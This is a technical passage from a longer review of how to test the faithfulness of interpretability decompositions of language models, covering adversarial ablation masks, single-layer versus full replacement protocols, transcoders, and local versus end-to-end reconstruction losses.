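A model that guessed uniformly among all tokens would diverge from the target by at most about 10.8 nats. At 160 steps, the substituted model diverges far more, because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens and gives almost no probability to the right ones. At 20 steps the damage is moderate, and Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that text generated under such masks still made some sense. They conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all to 160 or more.

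Such a search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the result. A better search might find worse masks in fewer steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues call their own search relatively primitive. The number of steps also means little on its own, because it depends on the step size. Their rule of thumb keeps the number of steps times the step size near 2, so a longer search takes smaller steps and tunes the masks more finely. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps, the step size and the number of texts that share the masks.

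### Persistent masks in training, fresh masks in evaluation

A full search at every training step would take too much compute, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of r values and continue to improve it from one batch to the next. Each position in each of the 64 sequences of a batch has its own values, which remain when new text replaces the old. The search updates them three times per training step, with a step size of 0.01. Three updates that small can't tune the masks closely to the current text, so the values that build up over many steps should be ones that do damage on many different texts.

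Because the decomposition and the masks change together under this shortcut, the decomposition might settle into a form that leaves the persistent masks stuck at a harmless setting even though much worse ones exist. A low training loss would then be little evidence that the decomposition holds up under the worst masks. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restart the search on every batch and give it more steps. At the end of training, the divergence under persistent masks was 0.57, while an evaluation with fresh masks gave 0.93. Part of the gap may come from other differences in the set-up, since each training step masks only some of the matrices.

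A decomposition trained without the adversarial loss, but with an otherwise identical configuration, did much worse than the one trained with it when r was small, that is, when the unimportant parts were almost completely removed. This is consistent with how random masks are drawn. They almost never remove nearly all the unimportant parts at once, so a decomposition trained only on random masks gets almost no practice with that case, whereas the adversarial search can push many masks down together.

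Bushnaq and colleagues also found that when they trained without an adversary, a search could find masks whose reconstruction was worse than random. This control run supports using the adversarial loss, but it is a single run on a single model.

### A bracket-closing circuit that looks complete

The choice of masks strongly affects what researchers conclude about a particular behaviour. In one case study, the target model predicts the closing bracket ">" after the prompt "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. To find which subcomponents produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and fitted new importance values for this prompt alone, rewarding a high probability for ">" and penalising total importance. The subcomponents whose importance stays above zero form a graph of the computation.

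Using the importances themselves as masks produced a graph with 14 subcomponents, which predicts the bracket correctly under importance masks but fails completely under worst-case masks. Fitting the importances under random and worst-case masks produced a graph with 158 subcomponents, about 11 times as many. This is still a small part of the roughly 820 important subcomponents that the prompt's four tokens would have at the model's average of 205 per position.

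An experiment on the target model suggests that the larger graph is closer to the truth. That graph contains five subcomponents in the layer 1 attention output matrix at the position of "v". Removing the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at that position from the target model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model depends on them. Removing them from the 158-part graph lowers the probability to 0.021 under worst-case masks but leaves it at about 1 under importance masks. A researcher relying on importance masks would therefore conclude that layer 1 attention doesn't matter for this prediction.

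The 14-part graph is still useful because it identifies parts that help to produce the answer, though it leaves out most of what the answer depends on. One of its paths runs from the opening bracket through the layer 0 MLP and the layer 2 attention to the MLPs of layers 2 and 3. Two of the graph's MLP subcomponents also matter a great deal in the target model. Removing one lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, such as a round bracket.

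A second case study has more complete figures. The target model predicts "her" with probability 0.586 after "The princess lost" and "his" with probability 0.512 after "The prince lost".

| Predicted word | Masks used to fit the graph | Subcomponents | Probability under importance masks | Under random masks | Under worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | Importance only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
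| her | Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| his | Random and worst-case | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part graph passes the random test, giving a higher probability than the target model does. It also works on a related prompt, "The lady lost", where it predicts "her" with a probability of 0.895 under importance masks. But it still fails under the worst-case search, with a probability below 0.0005. Fitting the graph under random masks doesn't help much. That produced a graph of 14 subcomponents whose worst-case probability was also below 0.0005.

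Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failure to pathways that favour other words. The six subcomponents are sufficient to raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress these competing pathways. This doesn't matter when everything else is removed, because the pathways are removed too, or when everything is present, because the rest of the network suppresses them. The worst-case masks keep the competing pathways and remove the parts that suppress them.

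Graphs fitted with importance masks often predict the answer better than the target model does, which Bushnaq and colleagues also take as a sign of unfaithfulness. This argument is weaker, because the 150-part graph reaches a probability of 1.000 under the same masks. The fitting rewards a high probability for one word without penalizing values above the target model's, so both kinds of graph can overshoot. Their method also permits fitting to the target model's full list of probabilities at that position, which would avoid this problem.

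The size of the robust graphs also doesn't show how many parts the model uses. The search behind the figures for "her" and "his" took only four steps, and the probability still fell below the target model's. Graphs that could withstand a stronger search would probably have to be larger. The search also ran on a single prompt instead of a batch with shared masks, so it could have exploited accidents of that prompt. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues let it adjust the masks only of subcomponents that already had some importance on the prompt, and drew the other masks at random.

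They believe the same problem affects much of the earlier work on finding subnetworks, since most of it removes parts without an adversary. Their evidence comes from a few short prompts in one small model, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a small subnetwork can reproduce a behaviour, withstand random ablations and carry over to a similar prompt while omitting most of what the prediction depends on.

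### Why complete robustness is too much to ask

A correct decomposition could still fail a thorough enough search over combinations of parts to remove. Theoretical models of superposition contain more circuits than neurons, and only a few circuits are active on any input. Because the circuits overlap, each inactive one adds a little interference noise. The noise from different circuits is uncorrelated, so most of it cancels and the network works. Calling the inactive circuits unimportant seems reasonable, but a search can find a combination of them whose removal stops the remaining noise from cancelling.

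Suppose that 100 inactive circuits each change a logit by 0.01, with random signs. Random masks, which weaken each contribution by a random amount, typically shift the total by 0.01 × √(100/3), or about 0.06. A worst-case search can remove only the roughly 50 negative contributions, which shifts the total by about 0.5. With 10,000 circuits, each a tenth as strong, random masks would still shift the total by about 0.06, but the worst-case shift would be about 5. A larger model could therefore look much less robust in the worst case even though its interference under ordinary conditions is the same.

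This is why Bushnaq and colleagues make all the texts in a batch share the same masks. Noise that is positive on one input may be negative on the next, so masks tuned to one input have little effect on the others. In the example with 100 circuits, if the signs are independent across 100 inputs, the best shared masks push a logit in a chosen direction by only about 0.04 on average. Sharing does not protect a pair that cancels on every input, because one mask setting shifts the logit by 5 on all of them.

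Interference therefore probably doesn't explain the divergences of 25 and 40 in the long searches. The 128 sequences in that evaluation shared the same masks, which should have removed most of the effect of noise tuned to single inputs. Flaws that recur across many texts are the more likely cause, although interference that points in the same direction on many inputs would also remain under shared masks. Bushnaq and colleagues list the result as a limitation and suspect that much higher robustness is possible.

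### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to this question. As a practical approach, they propose considering which ablations people would realistically perform with the decomposition, and on which inputs the resulting model has to work. If those ablations are unlikely to be among the harmful ones, incomplete robustness may not matter. They give the example of someone who erases a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that are important only in biological contexts. That choice is unrelated to the noise on a text about contract law, so it is very unlikely to match the one combination that would ruin the model's predictions there. If the decomposition had systematic flaws, however, the same edit could damage predictions on many unrelated texts.

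This proposal is weak because the tester must foresee how people will use the decomposition. It doesn't specify how many search steps to run or how much divergence is acceptable, so two groups could apply it to the same results and disagree. It also assumes that people choose ablations without optimising them. The six-part graph for "her" is a counterexample, because fitting importances to a prompt is a search through combinations of ablations. Such a search can find a combination that gives the desired output for the wrong reasons, as it did there. Anyone who uses an optimiser to choose which parts to remove therefore needs a more robust decomposition than someone who picks them by subject.

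The proposal suggests more specific tests than a general search. To check whether explanations combine, a tester can keep the subcomponents that are important on either of two inputs, remove all the others, and run both inputs. The robust graphs for "her" and "his" share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, so a tester could run both prompts on their union of 215. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar way to improve their search, which could concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch. To check an intended edit, a tester can remove the parts tied to one subject and measure the divergence on all other subjects.

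The argument about noise comes from theoretical models, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives evidence that trained networks contain such interference. The researchers rewrote their one-layer transformer in terms of about 331 million virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one unit (such as a token or a transcoder latent) on another. They measured a weight's effectiveness by the estimated KL divergence from removing it, and its helpfulness by the resulting increase in loss. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it.

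Most of the virtual weights have very little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. This supports the assumption that many of a network's connections hardly matter. But it is a weak test of whether the weights can be removed in every combination, because it removes all the chosen weights together. It doesn't show the effect of removing only those that push the output in one direction.

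The same measurements also make it harder to distinguish active circuits from inactive ones. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between the ones the model uses and the ones it doesn't. Any threshold for importance is therefore partly a choice about how much error to accept, and a stronger search will find more damage from removing parts just below the threshold.

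Some interference is also too strong to dismiss as noise. For a latent that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the weights with the largest effects include harmful ones as well as helpful ones. A decomposition would have to keep the harmful weights to pass a test scored by KL divergence, because they influence the target model's predictions, but removing them would improve its score on a test that uses cross-entropy loss.

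## Replacing one matrix, several or all of them

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model covers 24 matrices. A tester has to choose the masks and decide how many of these matrices to replace at once. If the tester replaces only one, it receives the same activations as in the target model, and original weights process its output. If the tester replaces all 24, most of them receive activations that other replacements have already altered. Either test can be harder to pass than the other.

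### Two meanings of "layerwise"

Researchers use "layerwise" both for replacing one layer at a time and for comparing activations at the replaced layer's own output, but a method can do one without the other. The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues includes a "layerwise" loss that replaces a single matrix but compares predictions at the end of the network. Transcoders are usually trained layerwise in the other sense, by comparing each transcoder's output with the output of the MLP layer it approximates.

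The meaning of "layer" also varies. In the 2025 paper on the stochastic method, the term means one weight matrix, whereas a transcoder replaces both matrices of an MLP layer.

### Three replacement protocols

In their comparison with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- Single-layer: the tester replaces one layer and leaves the rest of the network as it was.
- Clean-input: the tester replaces all the layers, but each replacement reads the activations that the original model has at that point. This means running the original model alongside the substituted one.
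- Error-propagating: the tester replaces all the layers, and each replacement reads what the earlier replacements have produced, errors included.

A perfect reconstruction would score about the same whether one matrix, several or all of them were replaced, so a large difference between these scores is a sign that something is wrong.

Replacing one layer at a time shows which layer is responsible for a change in the predictions, because only that layer differs. But it can miss the removal of a contribution that other layers make up for. Suppose that two layers each add 5 to the logit of the correct token, and that the only alternative has a logit of 0. Deleting either contribution raises the loss by only 0.007 nats, while deleting both raises it by 0.69. A tester who replaced one layer at a time could conclude that neither contribution matters. Trained networks may well contain such backups.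 Bushnaq and colleagues mention "self-repair", in which a network still produces an output after losing a part it normally uses to compute that output.

Clean-input replacement would reveal this problem, because the errors of all the layers affect the final prediction together. However, it doesn't test how a replacement performs when its input contains errors from other replacements. It can also hide a failed layer, because later replacements read the original activations, which already contain the result that layer should have produced.

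Error-propagating replacement is the closest of the three to a network that runs on its own, and it shows whether errors grow as they pass through the layers. But it compares only the final outputs, so a good score can mean either that every layer is accurate or that the layers' errors cancel out.

### Accumulation and compensation

A network of two multiplications shows both ways in which errors can combine. The true weights are 2 and 3, and the input is 1, so the correct output is 6. The table gives the output for three pairs of weights under each protocol.

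| First and second weight | Only the first replaced | Only the second replaced | Both, clean inputs | Both, errors passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (original) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.8 and 2.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.86 |
| 1.8 and 3.33 | 5.4 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6 |

The weights 1.8 and 2.7 are each 10% too low. Using either one alone makes the output 10% too low, and using both makes it 19% too low because the errors accumulate.

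In the last row, the first weight was replaced with 1.8, and the second was then trained until the whole chain gave the right answer, which made it 3.33. But given the clean input of 2, the second step now produces 6.67 instead of the original 6. Only a test that changes the second step's input, or replaces one step at a time, can detect this compensation. An analyst who looked only at the complete chain would wrongly conclude that the network multiplies by 1.8 and then by 3.33.

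In this chain, the clean-input column is the same as the column for replacing only the second weight, because the first replacement's output feeds only into the second weight, which receives the clean input instead. In a transformer, that output would also enter the residual stream, where the outputs of all layers add up, so replacements can compensate for each other's errors even under clean inputs. If two layers should contribute 2 and 3 to the stream, replacements that contribute 1.8 and 3.2 leave the total of 5 unchanged, although both are wrong.

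Errors can accumulate when a tester replaces several matrices, and the problem grows with the number replaced. If each of 48 multiplications in a chain gave a result 1% too small, the final output would be 62% of its proper value. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. Their method approximates each matrix by the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. To replace a single matrix, they only fit these factors to reproduce its outputs on sample text. To limit accumulated error in the full replacement, they then adjusted the nonzero entries of all the factors together to improve next-token prediction.

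Yan and colleagues report that the full replacement works well after this adjustment. But the adjustment trains many replacements together on the final result, which is how the second weight in the example became 3.33. It also optimizes for low loss on real text, which does not require the same predictions as GPT-2. Inserting each adjusted matrix alone into the original GPT-2 would show how much of the improvement depends on the replacements compensating for one another.

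### Training on one matrix and on all of them

The stochastic method uses both kinds of replacement during training. For one draw of random masks, its two losses are

L_all = D( f(x; W₁′, W₂′, …, W_L′), f(x; W₁, W₂, …, W_L) )

L_single = (1/L) Σ D( f(x; W₁, …, W_l′, …, W_L), f(x; W₁, W₂, …, W_L) )

Here L is the number of matrices, W_l′ is matrix l with random masks on its subcomponents, and f(x; …) is the network's output on input x with the listed weights. D measures the mismatch between two outputs, and is the KL divergence for language models. The sum has one term for each matrix.

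Bushnaq and colleagues added L_single because L_all is noisy. L_all applies random masks to every subcomponent in the network, so the training signal for one matrix also contains the effects of masking all the others. L_single masks the subcomponents of only one matrix, so any mismatch in the output must come from that matrix.

In theory, L_single should hardly change which decomposition is best. If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, replacing one matrix is a special case of replacing all of them, with every r in the other matrices equal to 1. In practice, independent random draws of r would never produce this case.

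By 2026 the emphasis had shifted from noise to the variety of ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the two losses worked better together than either did alone because together they cover a structurally more diverse set. Both explanations are plausible, and the published toy-model runs do not distinguish between them because they all gave the two losses equal weight.

In the two-step example, a weight decomposition could reproduce the compensating pair by splitting 2 into 1.8 + 0.2 and 3 into 3.33 − 0.33, and assigning importance 0 to the parts 0.2 and −0.33.

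| Part 0.2 of the first weight | Part −0.33 of the second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 6 |
| removed | removed | 6 |
| half strength | half strength | 6.02 |
| kept | removed | 6.67 |
| removed | kept | 5.4 |

The decomposition has parameter faithfulness, and removing all the unimportant parts leaves the output unchanged. But it fails when only one of the two weights changes, the case L_single tests. The two parts cancel, like the +5 and −5 pair, but they are in different matrices. For a weight decomposition, then, the strict test over all masks already includes single-matrix replacement. A transcoder has no setting that restores the original layer, so a tester has to check each protocol separately.

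The drawback of L_single is the amount of computation it requires. For each draw of masks, the network runs once for L_all and once per decomposed matrix for L_single. The deepest toy network in the 2025 paper had six decomposed matrices, so it needed seven masked runs per draw. The language model would need 25. Its decomposition took 400,000 training steps, so these two losses alone would have required 10 million masked runs.

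The published formula and pseudocode for L_single also differ slightly. The formula keeps the original weights in the matrices that aren't masked, while the pseudocode replaces each of those matrices with the sum of its subcomponents at full strength. The two agree once the subcomponents add up to the original weights, but early in training the pseudocode changes every matrix a little, even when it masks only one.

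### Masking a random subset

For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues merge the two losses into one. At every token position of every text, they draw a number k between 1 and 24 and choose k matrices at random. These matrices receive random masks, and the others keep their original weights. This requires only one masked run of the network, so it takes no more compute than L_all.

Drawing the number of masked matrices first, uniformly from 1 to 24, means that training regularly includes the cases where one matrix is masked and where all 24 are. Each case has a chance of 1 in 24. A training step covers 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions, so each case occurs at about 1,365 positions per step. If a coin flip decided separately whether to mask each matrix, the total would almost always be close to 12. Exactly one masked matrix would occur about once in 700,000 draws, and all 24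 about once in 17 million.

When only one matrix is masked at a position, that position can still receive errors from other matrices. The scheme draws separately for each position, and attention brings in information from earlier positions where other matrices are masked. Runs that replace one matrix throughout a text don't have this problem, so the scheme brings back some of the noise that L_single was meant to avoid. In exchange for losing clean single-matrix tests, it covers a much wider range of combinations with about one twenty-fifth of the compute.

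The adversarial loss also uses random subsets of the matrices. With either loss, an average of 12.5 matrices have masks at each position, so the decomposition's KL divergence of 0.24 under random masks does not measure the effect of replacing the whole model.

### Transcoders outside their own protocol

To find out how much the protocol matters, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for the four MLP layers of the 67-million-parameter model in three ways and tested each set under all three protocols. One set was trained with clean inputs, another with errors passed on, and a third with each transcoder trained alone while the other three MLP layers stayed original. Like the weight decomposition, all the transcoders were trained on the KL divergence of the final predictions, so the training objective does not explain the differences. The transcoders used an average of 8, 16 or 32 latents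 at a time.

The table shows results for per-layer transcoders and for the weight decomposition, which here keeps the MLP subcomponents with a causal importance above 0.

| Substitute for the MLP layers | Test | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | Clean inputs | 0.18 at best |
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | Errors passed on | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | Errors passed on | 0.32 at best |
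| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | Clean inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained singly | One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Transcoders trained singly | All four together | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Weight decomposition | All three protocols | 0.32 to 0.42 |

In the mismatched results, the loss rises 2.9 to 3.5 nats above the target model's 2.71, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to between 0.2% and 0.4%. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

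Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained together, with errors passed from one to the next, have learned both to approximate their own MLP layers and to correct the typical errors of earlier transcoders. When such a transcoder receives clean inputs, it still applies these corrections, even though the errors are absent.

Unfamiliar inputs alone probably don't explain why the clean-input transcoders raised the loss by around 3 nats. These transcoders were not trained on inputs containing errors, and any network can do badly on unfamiliar inputs. But the transcoders trained singly were not trained on such inputs either, and they raised the loss by less than 1 nat when all four were in place. Compensation within the residual stream would explain the larger rise, because the outputs of the clean-input transcoders need to fit together only when every transcoder receives the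 original activations.

The singly trained transcoders also suggest how ordinary errors accumulate in this model. Four times their individual rise would be 0.52 to 0.76 nats. The observed rise is somewhat higher, at 0.56 to 0.99 nats, so the errors roughly add up and perhaps slightly worsen each other.

### Whether the gap is a cost of faithfulness

The weight decomposition is much more stable than the transcoders, but it does not have the lowest loss in every test. With clean inputs it raises the loss by about 0.42 nats, compared with 0.23 for the matching transcoders with 16 latents and 0.18 for those with 32. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "the expected cost of faithfulness". A substitute that has learned to offset a particular pattern of errors will do better on that pattern than one that has not.

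The tests that replaced all four layers are consistent with this. The transcoders that beat the weight decomposition had been trained together, and they failed badly when the protocol changed. The transcoders trained separately, which could not adapt to one another, did worse than the weight decomposition when all four were used.

Compensation between layers cannot explain the difference in the single-layer results. When a tester replaces only one layer, there are no errors from other replacements to offset. Yet the weight decomposition raises the loss by at least 0.32 nats, while the singly trained transcoders raise it by 0.13 to 0.19 nats.

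The difference may have other causes. A transcoder can compute functions that no selection of the original weights could compute. The decomposition also has to work under random and adversarial masks, which are not applied to the transcoders. These could count as drawbacks of faithfulness in a broader sense. Part of the difference may come from the number of parts in use. The decomposition uses about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix, averaged over the whole model, or 17 for the two matrices of an MLP layer if these are typical. That is close to the transcoders with 16 latents and well below those with 32. The decomposition may also be less accurate than it could be. A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, since the decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million.

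A second group also had difficulty with single matrices. Yan and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition to one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and three Qwen2.5 models. They wanted to compare methods only where the losses of the replacements differed by at most 0.001 nats. The original version of the method, trained on final predictions, did not meet this threshold, so they used a variant trained on the matrix's own outputs instead. The threshold was demanding, and Yan and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so they may not have tuned adversarial parameter decomposition as thoroughly as its inventors would have. Still, the shortfall did not depend on replacing other matrices at the same time.

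The experiment also leaves open why the weight decomposition is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons. The decomposition is trained with masks on many different subsets of matrices, which resemble all three protocols, and its subcomponents add up to the original weights and use the original nonlinear functions. Each set of transcoders was trained under only one protocol. Training transcoders on a random mixture of protocols would show how much of the stability comes from varied training. If they were as stable as the weight decomposition, the result would support varied training more than decomposing weights.

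The weight decomposition may have another advantage when errors are passed on. A transcoder chooses its active latents from the altered activations that reach it. In the method as Bushnaq and colleagues define it, the importance predictor reads the target model's activations, so the subcomponents to keep are chosen from clean activations even though the masked matrices act on altered ones. If the evaluation followed this definition, some of the stability comes from giving the predictor clean activations. Calculating the importances from the substituted model's own activations would be a stricter test.

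### A smaller rise from replacing more

The figures for the weight decomposition are puzzling. They can be compared with the earlier result for the whole model because both used the same threshold for keeping subcomponents.

| What the tester replaces | Number of matrices | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP layer, averaged over the four | 2 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| All four MLP layers | 8 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
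| All attention and MLP layers | 24 | 0.23 |

Here the loss stays about the same whether one MLP layer changes or four, and it is lower when the attention matrices change as well. We would expect it to rise as more matrices change, as it did for the singly trained transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues do not explain why the figures for the MLP layers exceed 0.23.

Differences between the evaluations may explain this. The 0.23 comes from a separate table, and the two tests may have used different texts or treated the remainder differently. If so, comparing the first and last rows means little. Such differences would not explain why replacing one layer degrades the model as much as replacing four, because those figures come from the same experiment.

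Overlapping errors could explain part of that. If replacing any one MLP layer spoils the predictions for the same difficult tokens, replacing the others as well will not make those tokens much worse. But the errors of the individually trained transcoders did add up in the same model, so this kind of overlap would have to be specific to the decomposition.

The remaining possibility is compensation, where the selected subcomponents in different matrices partly offset each other's errors. Replacing only some of the matrices would then leave some errors without their offsets, and the loss would be higher than for a complete replacement. In the two-step example, the output is wrong when only one weight changes and right when both do. If there is compensation, similar scores under the three protocols would be weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. Training on random subsets discourages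 such offsets because it penalises combinations that succeed only when everything changes together. But it rarely comes near the case tested here, in which all the unimportant subcomponents are absent at once.

The answer affects the claim about how much faithfulness worsens performance. If the true rise for the four MLP layers were 0.23 or less, the weight decomposition would match the clean-input transcoders with 16 latents, leaving little difference to explain. A tester could settle this by running one batch of text with the same selection of subcomponents in each MLP layer alone, in all four, in the attention layers only, and in all 24 matrices, and reporting both the loss and the KL divergence each time. Deeper models would need the same tests, because four layers leave little room for errors to accumulate.

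## Comparing at the replaced layer or at the final output

Most of the scores so far compare the final predictions of the substituted model with those of the target model. A tester can also compare activations at the output of the replaced matrix. A replacement can pass one of these comparisons and fail the other. The choice also affects which parts a decomposition finds, because researchers train decompositions on one comparison or the other.

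### How the two criteria disagree

Local reconstruction gives the original matrix W and its replacement W′ the same input activation x and measures the squared error between their outputs:

E_local = ‖Wx − W′x‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two output vectors, averaged over many token positions. End-to-end reconstruction passes both outputs through the rest of the network and compares the predictions:

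E_end = D( f(Wx), f(W′x) )

Here f stands for everything the network does after the matrix, and D is the KL divergence. If the local error is zero, the end-to-end error is zero too, because the rest of the network receives the same input. But every sparse replacement makes some error, and the two criteria weight errors differently.

Suppose the correct output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. They multiply it by 3 to get the logit of a token whose only competitor has a logit of 0.

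| Output of the matrix | Squared error | Probability of the token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), correct | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 100 | 95% | 0 |

The reconstruction (10, 0) has 1% of the squared error of (0, 1), but it loses all the information that affects the prediction. If the two numbers vary independently from text to text and a decomposition can use only one subcomponent per position, training on local error will produce a subcomponent that writes the first number, while training on the final output will produce one that writes the second.

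For small errors, the KL divergence is itself close to a weighted squared error. If e is the difference between the two outputs, then

D ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Local error leaves F out and counts all directions equally. In the example, F has a single nonzero entry, about 0.41 for the second number. An error of 0.1 in that number costs about 0.002 nats, while an error of any size in the first number costs nothing.

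*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) examines the direction along which GPT-2 small's activations vary most just before layer 10. The activations have very large values in this direction at the first token of a text. At later tokens, replacing the value with one from another text changed the model's predictions by only 0.01 nats of KL divergence, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variation. A sparse autoencoder trained on local error still reproduced the direction accurately, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster that pointed partly away from it. An autoencoder trained on the final predictions and on activations in later layers had only two latents in that cluster.

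### The case for comparing final outputs

Superposition makes this kind of irrelevant activity common. Suppose that the circuits needed on an input write a vector of length 1, while 1,000 unneeded circuits each write a vector of length 0.05 in a random direction. The sum of the unneeded vectors has a squared length of about 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5. Correctly leaving them all out therefore adds more squared error than leaving out the useful vector. A decomposition could achieve a low local error only by treating many of the unneeded circuits as important. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't normally train on hidden activations because a perfect match would include "superposition noise" that is irrelevant to performance.

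Braun, Taylor and colleagues developed end-to-end training for sparse autoencoders two years earlier. Their autoencoders replaced the residual stream at one point in GPT-2 small. They trained three kinds, all with a penalty on the number of active latents. The first minimised the squared error at the replaced activation, and the second minimised the KL divergence of the final predictions. The third minimised the KL divergence plus the squared error at every layer after the replaced one. The table shows three autoencoders at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts.

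| Where training compares | Latents in use per token (L0) | Living latents | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The locally trained autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many latents per token as the one trained only on predictions. Giving it a larger dictionary or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference, so it wasn't simply undertrained. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

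The training criterion can also change which of two methods looks better. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the 67-million-parameter model, their weight decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained on local error with the same number of active parts. Once they trained the transcoders on the KL divergence too, the decomposition lost this general advantage. At least part of the original gap therefore came from the training criterion rather than from decomposing weights instead of activations.

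### Right answers by another route

Matching only the final predictions leaves the activations in the intermediate layers unconstrained. The autoencoder trained on predictions alone had much larger errors at every later layer than the locally trained one, even though the two raised the loss equally. Braun and colleagues concluded that the outputs of the autoencoder trained on predictions may take a different route through the network. For instance, an autoencoder could use a transformation in a later layer that GPT-2 normally uses for something else.

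Some of the difference is harmless because it is only a difference in length. At layer 10, the end-to-end autoencoder's outputs were on average 15% as long as the original activations (excluding the first token), compared with 91% for the local autoencoder. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the vector's direction matters more than its length. But the shrinkage also makes the vector smaller relative to what later layers add to it, and correcting for length removed only part of the error.

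Adding the squared error at later layers fixed most of the problem. The errors there fell almost to those of the local autoencoder, while the number of latents in use stayed far lower. Leaving the replaced layer out of the comparison was important because it let the autoencoder drop activity that no later layer uses. In the example, the reconstruction (0, 1) would pass this combined test if later layers ignore the first number. In a transformer, however, the residual stream carries the first number forward unchanged, so squared error at later layers still penalises dropping it somewhat.

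Much less compute may be enough to get most of the benefit of end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on local error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This removed 20–50% of the rise in loss and roughly matched full end-to-end training in most settings. Several other small repairs gave similar gains, but the gains were not additive. Karvonen takes this as a sign that local training finds useful latents but leaves one common error that is easy to correct.

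The exception was the sparsest setting he tried, with 20 latents per token, where the short final stage did worse than full end-to-end training. The example suggests that this is because an autoencoder with few latents can represent only one of the two numbers, and local training will have made it represent the wrong one, whereas an autoencoder with plenty of latents can represent both. The lower loss also didn't consistently make the latents more useful. For one type of autoencoder, single latents became better at detecting known concepts, but removing latents became less effective at correcting a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue.

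### The case for comparing locally

In a deep network, a matrix affects the final predictions through many later layers, so the training signal it gets from those predictions is indirect. A local comparison gives the signal at the matrix itself. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that parameter decomposition needs this local signal to work on large models. Yan and colleagues' experience supports this argument, since they also switched to a local version of the adversarial method after the original failed to meet their loss threshold.

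Cao and colleagues' other argument is that activations can help to choose among the many possible ways to split a matrix. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, learns a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at a token position and activates a few latents, 32 on average.
2. A decoder rebuilds the residual stream from these latents, and training penalises the squared error.
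3. Each latent is paired with one subcomponent of the matrix. The subcomponent runs at full strength when its latent is active and is switched off otherwise.
4. Training adds up the outputs of the active subcomponents and penalises the squared error from the matrix's true output. This is the local loss, which Cao and colleagues call the internal loss.

The two-by-two matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), shows how activations can narrow the choice. If the residual stream usually contains a multiple of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), a sparse autoencoder will learn one latent for each. On the input (2, 0) only one latent is active, so one subcomponent has to produce the whole output of (6, 2). Subcomponent A can do this, but neither term of the singular value decomposition can. If the inputs were instead multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the singular value decomposition would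 be the right split.

The method has no loss that requires the subcomponents to add up to W, and none that requires unimportant subcomponents to be removable in any combination. Its training therefore targets only the weak test and does not enforce parameter faithfulness or mechanistic faithfulness.

### The experiment on three larger models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix of layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B. They used 24,576 subcomponents for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two, and trained on 2 billion tokens. They compared their method with adversarial parameter decomposition and with a single-matrix transcoder. Like their method, the transcoder trains on the local loss, but it uses the same vectors to choose the active parts and to read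 the input.

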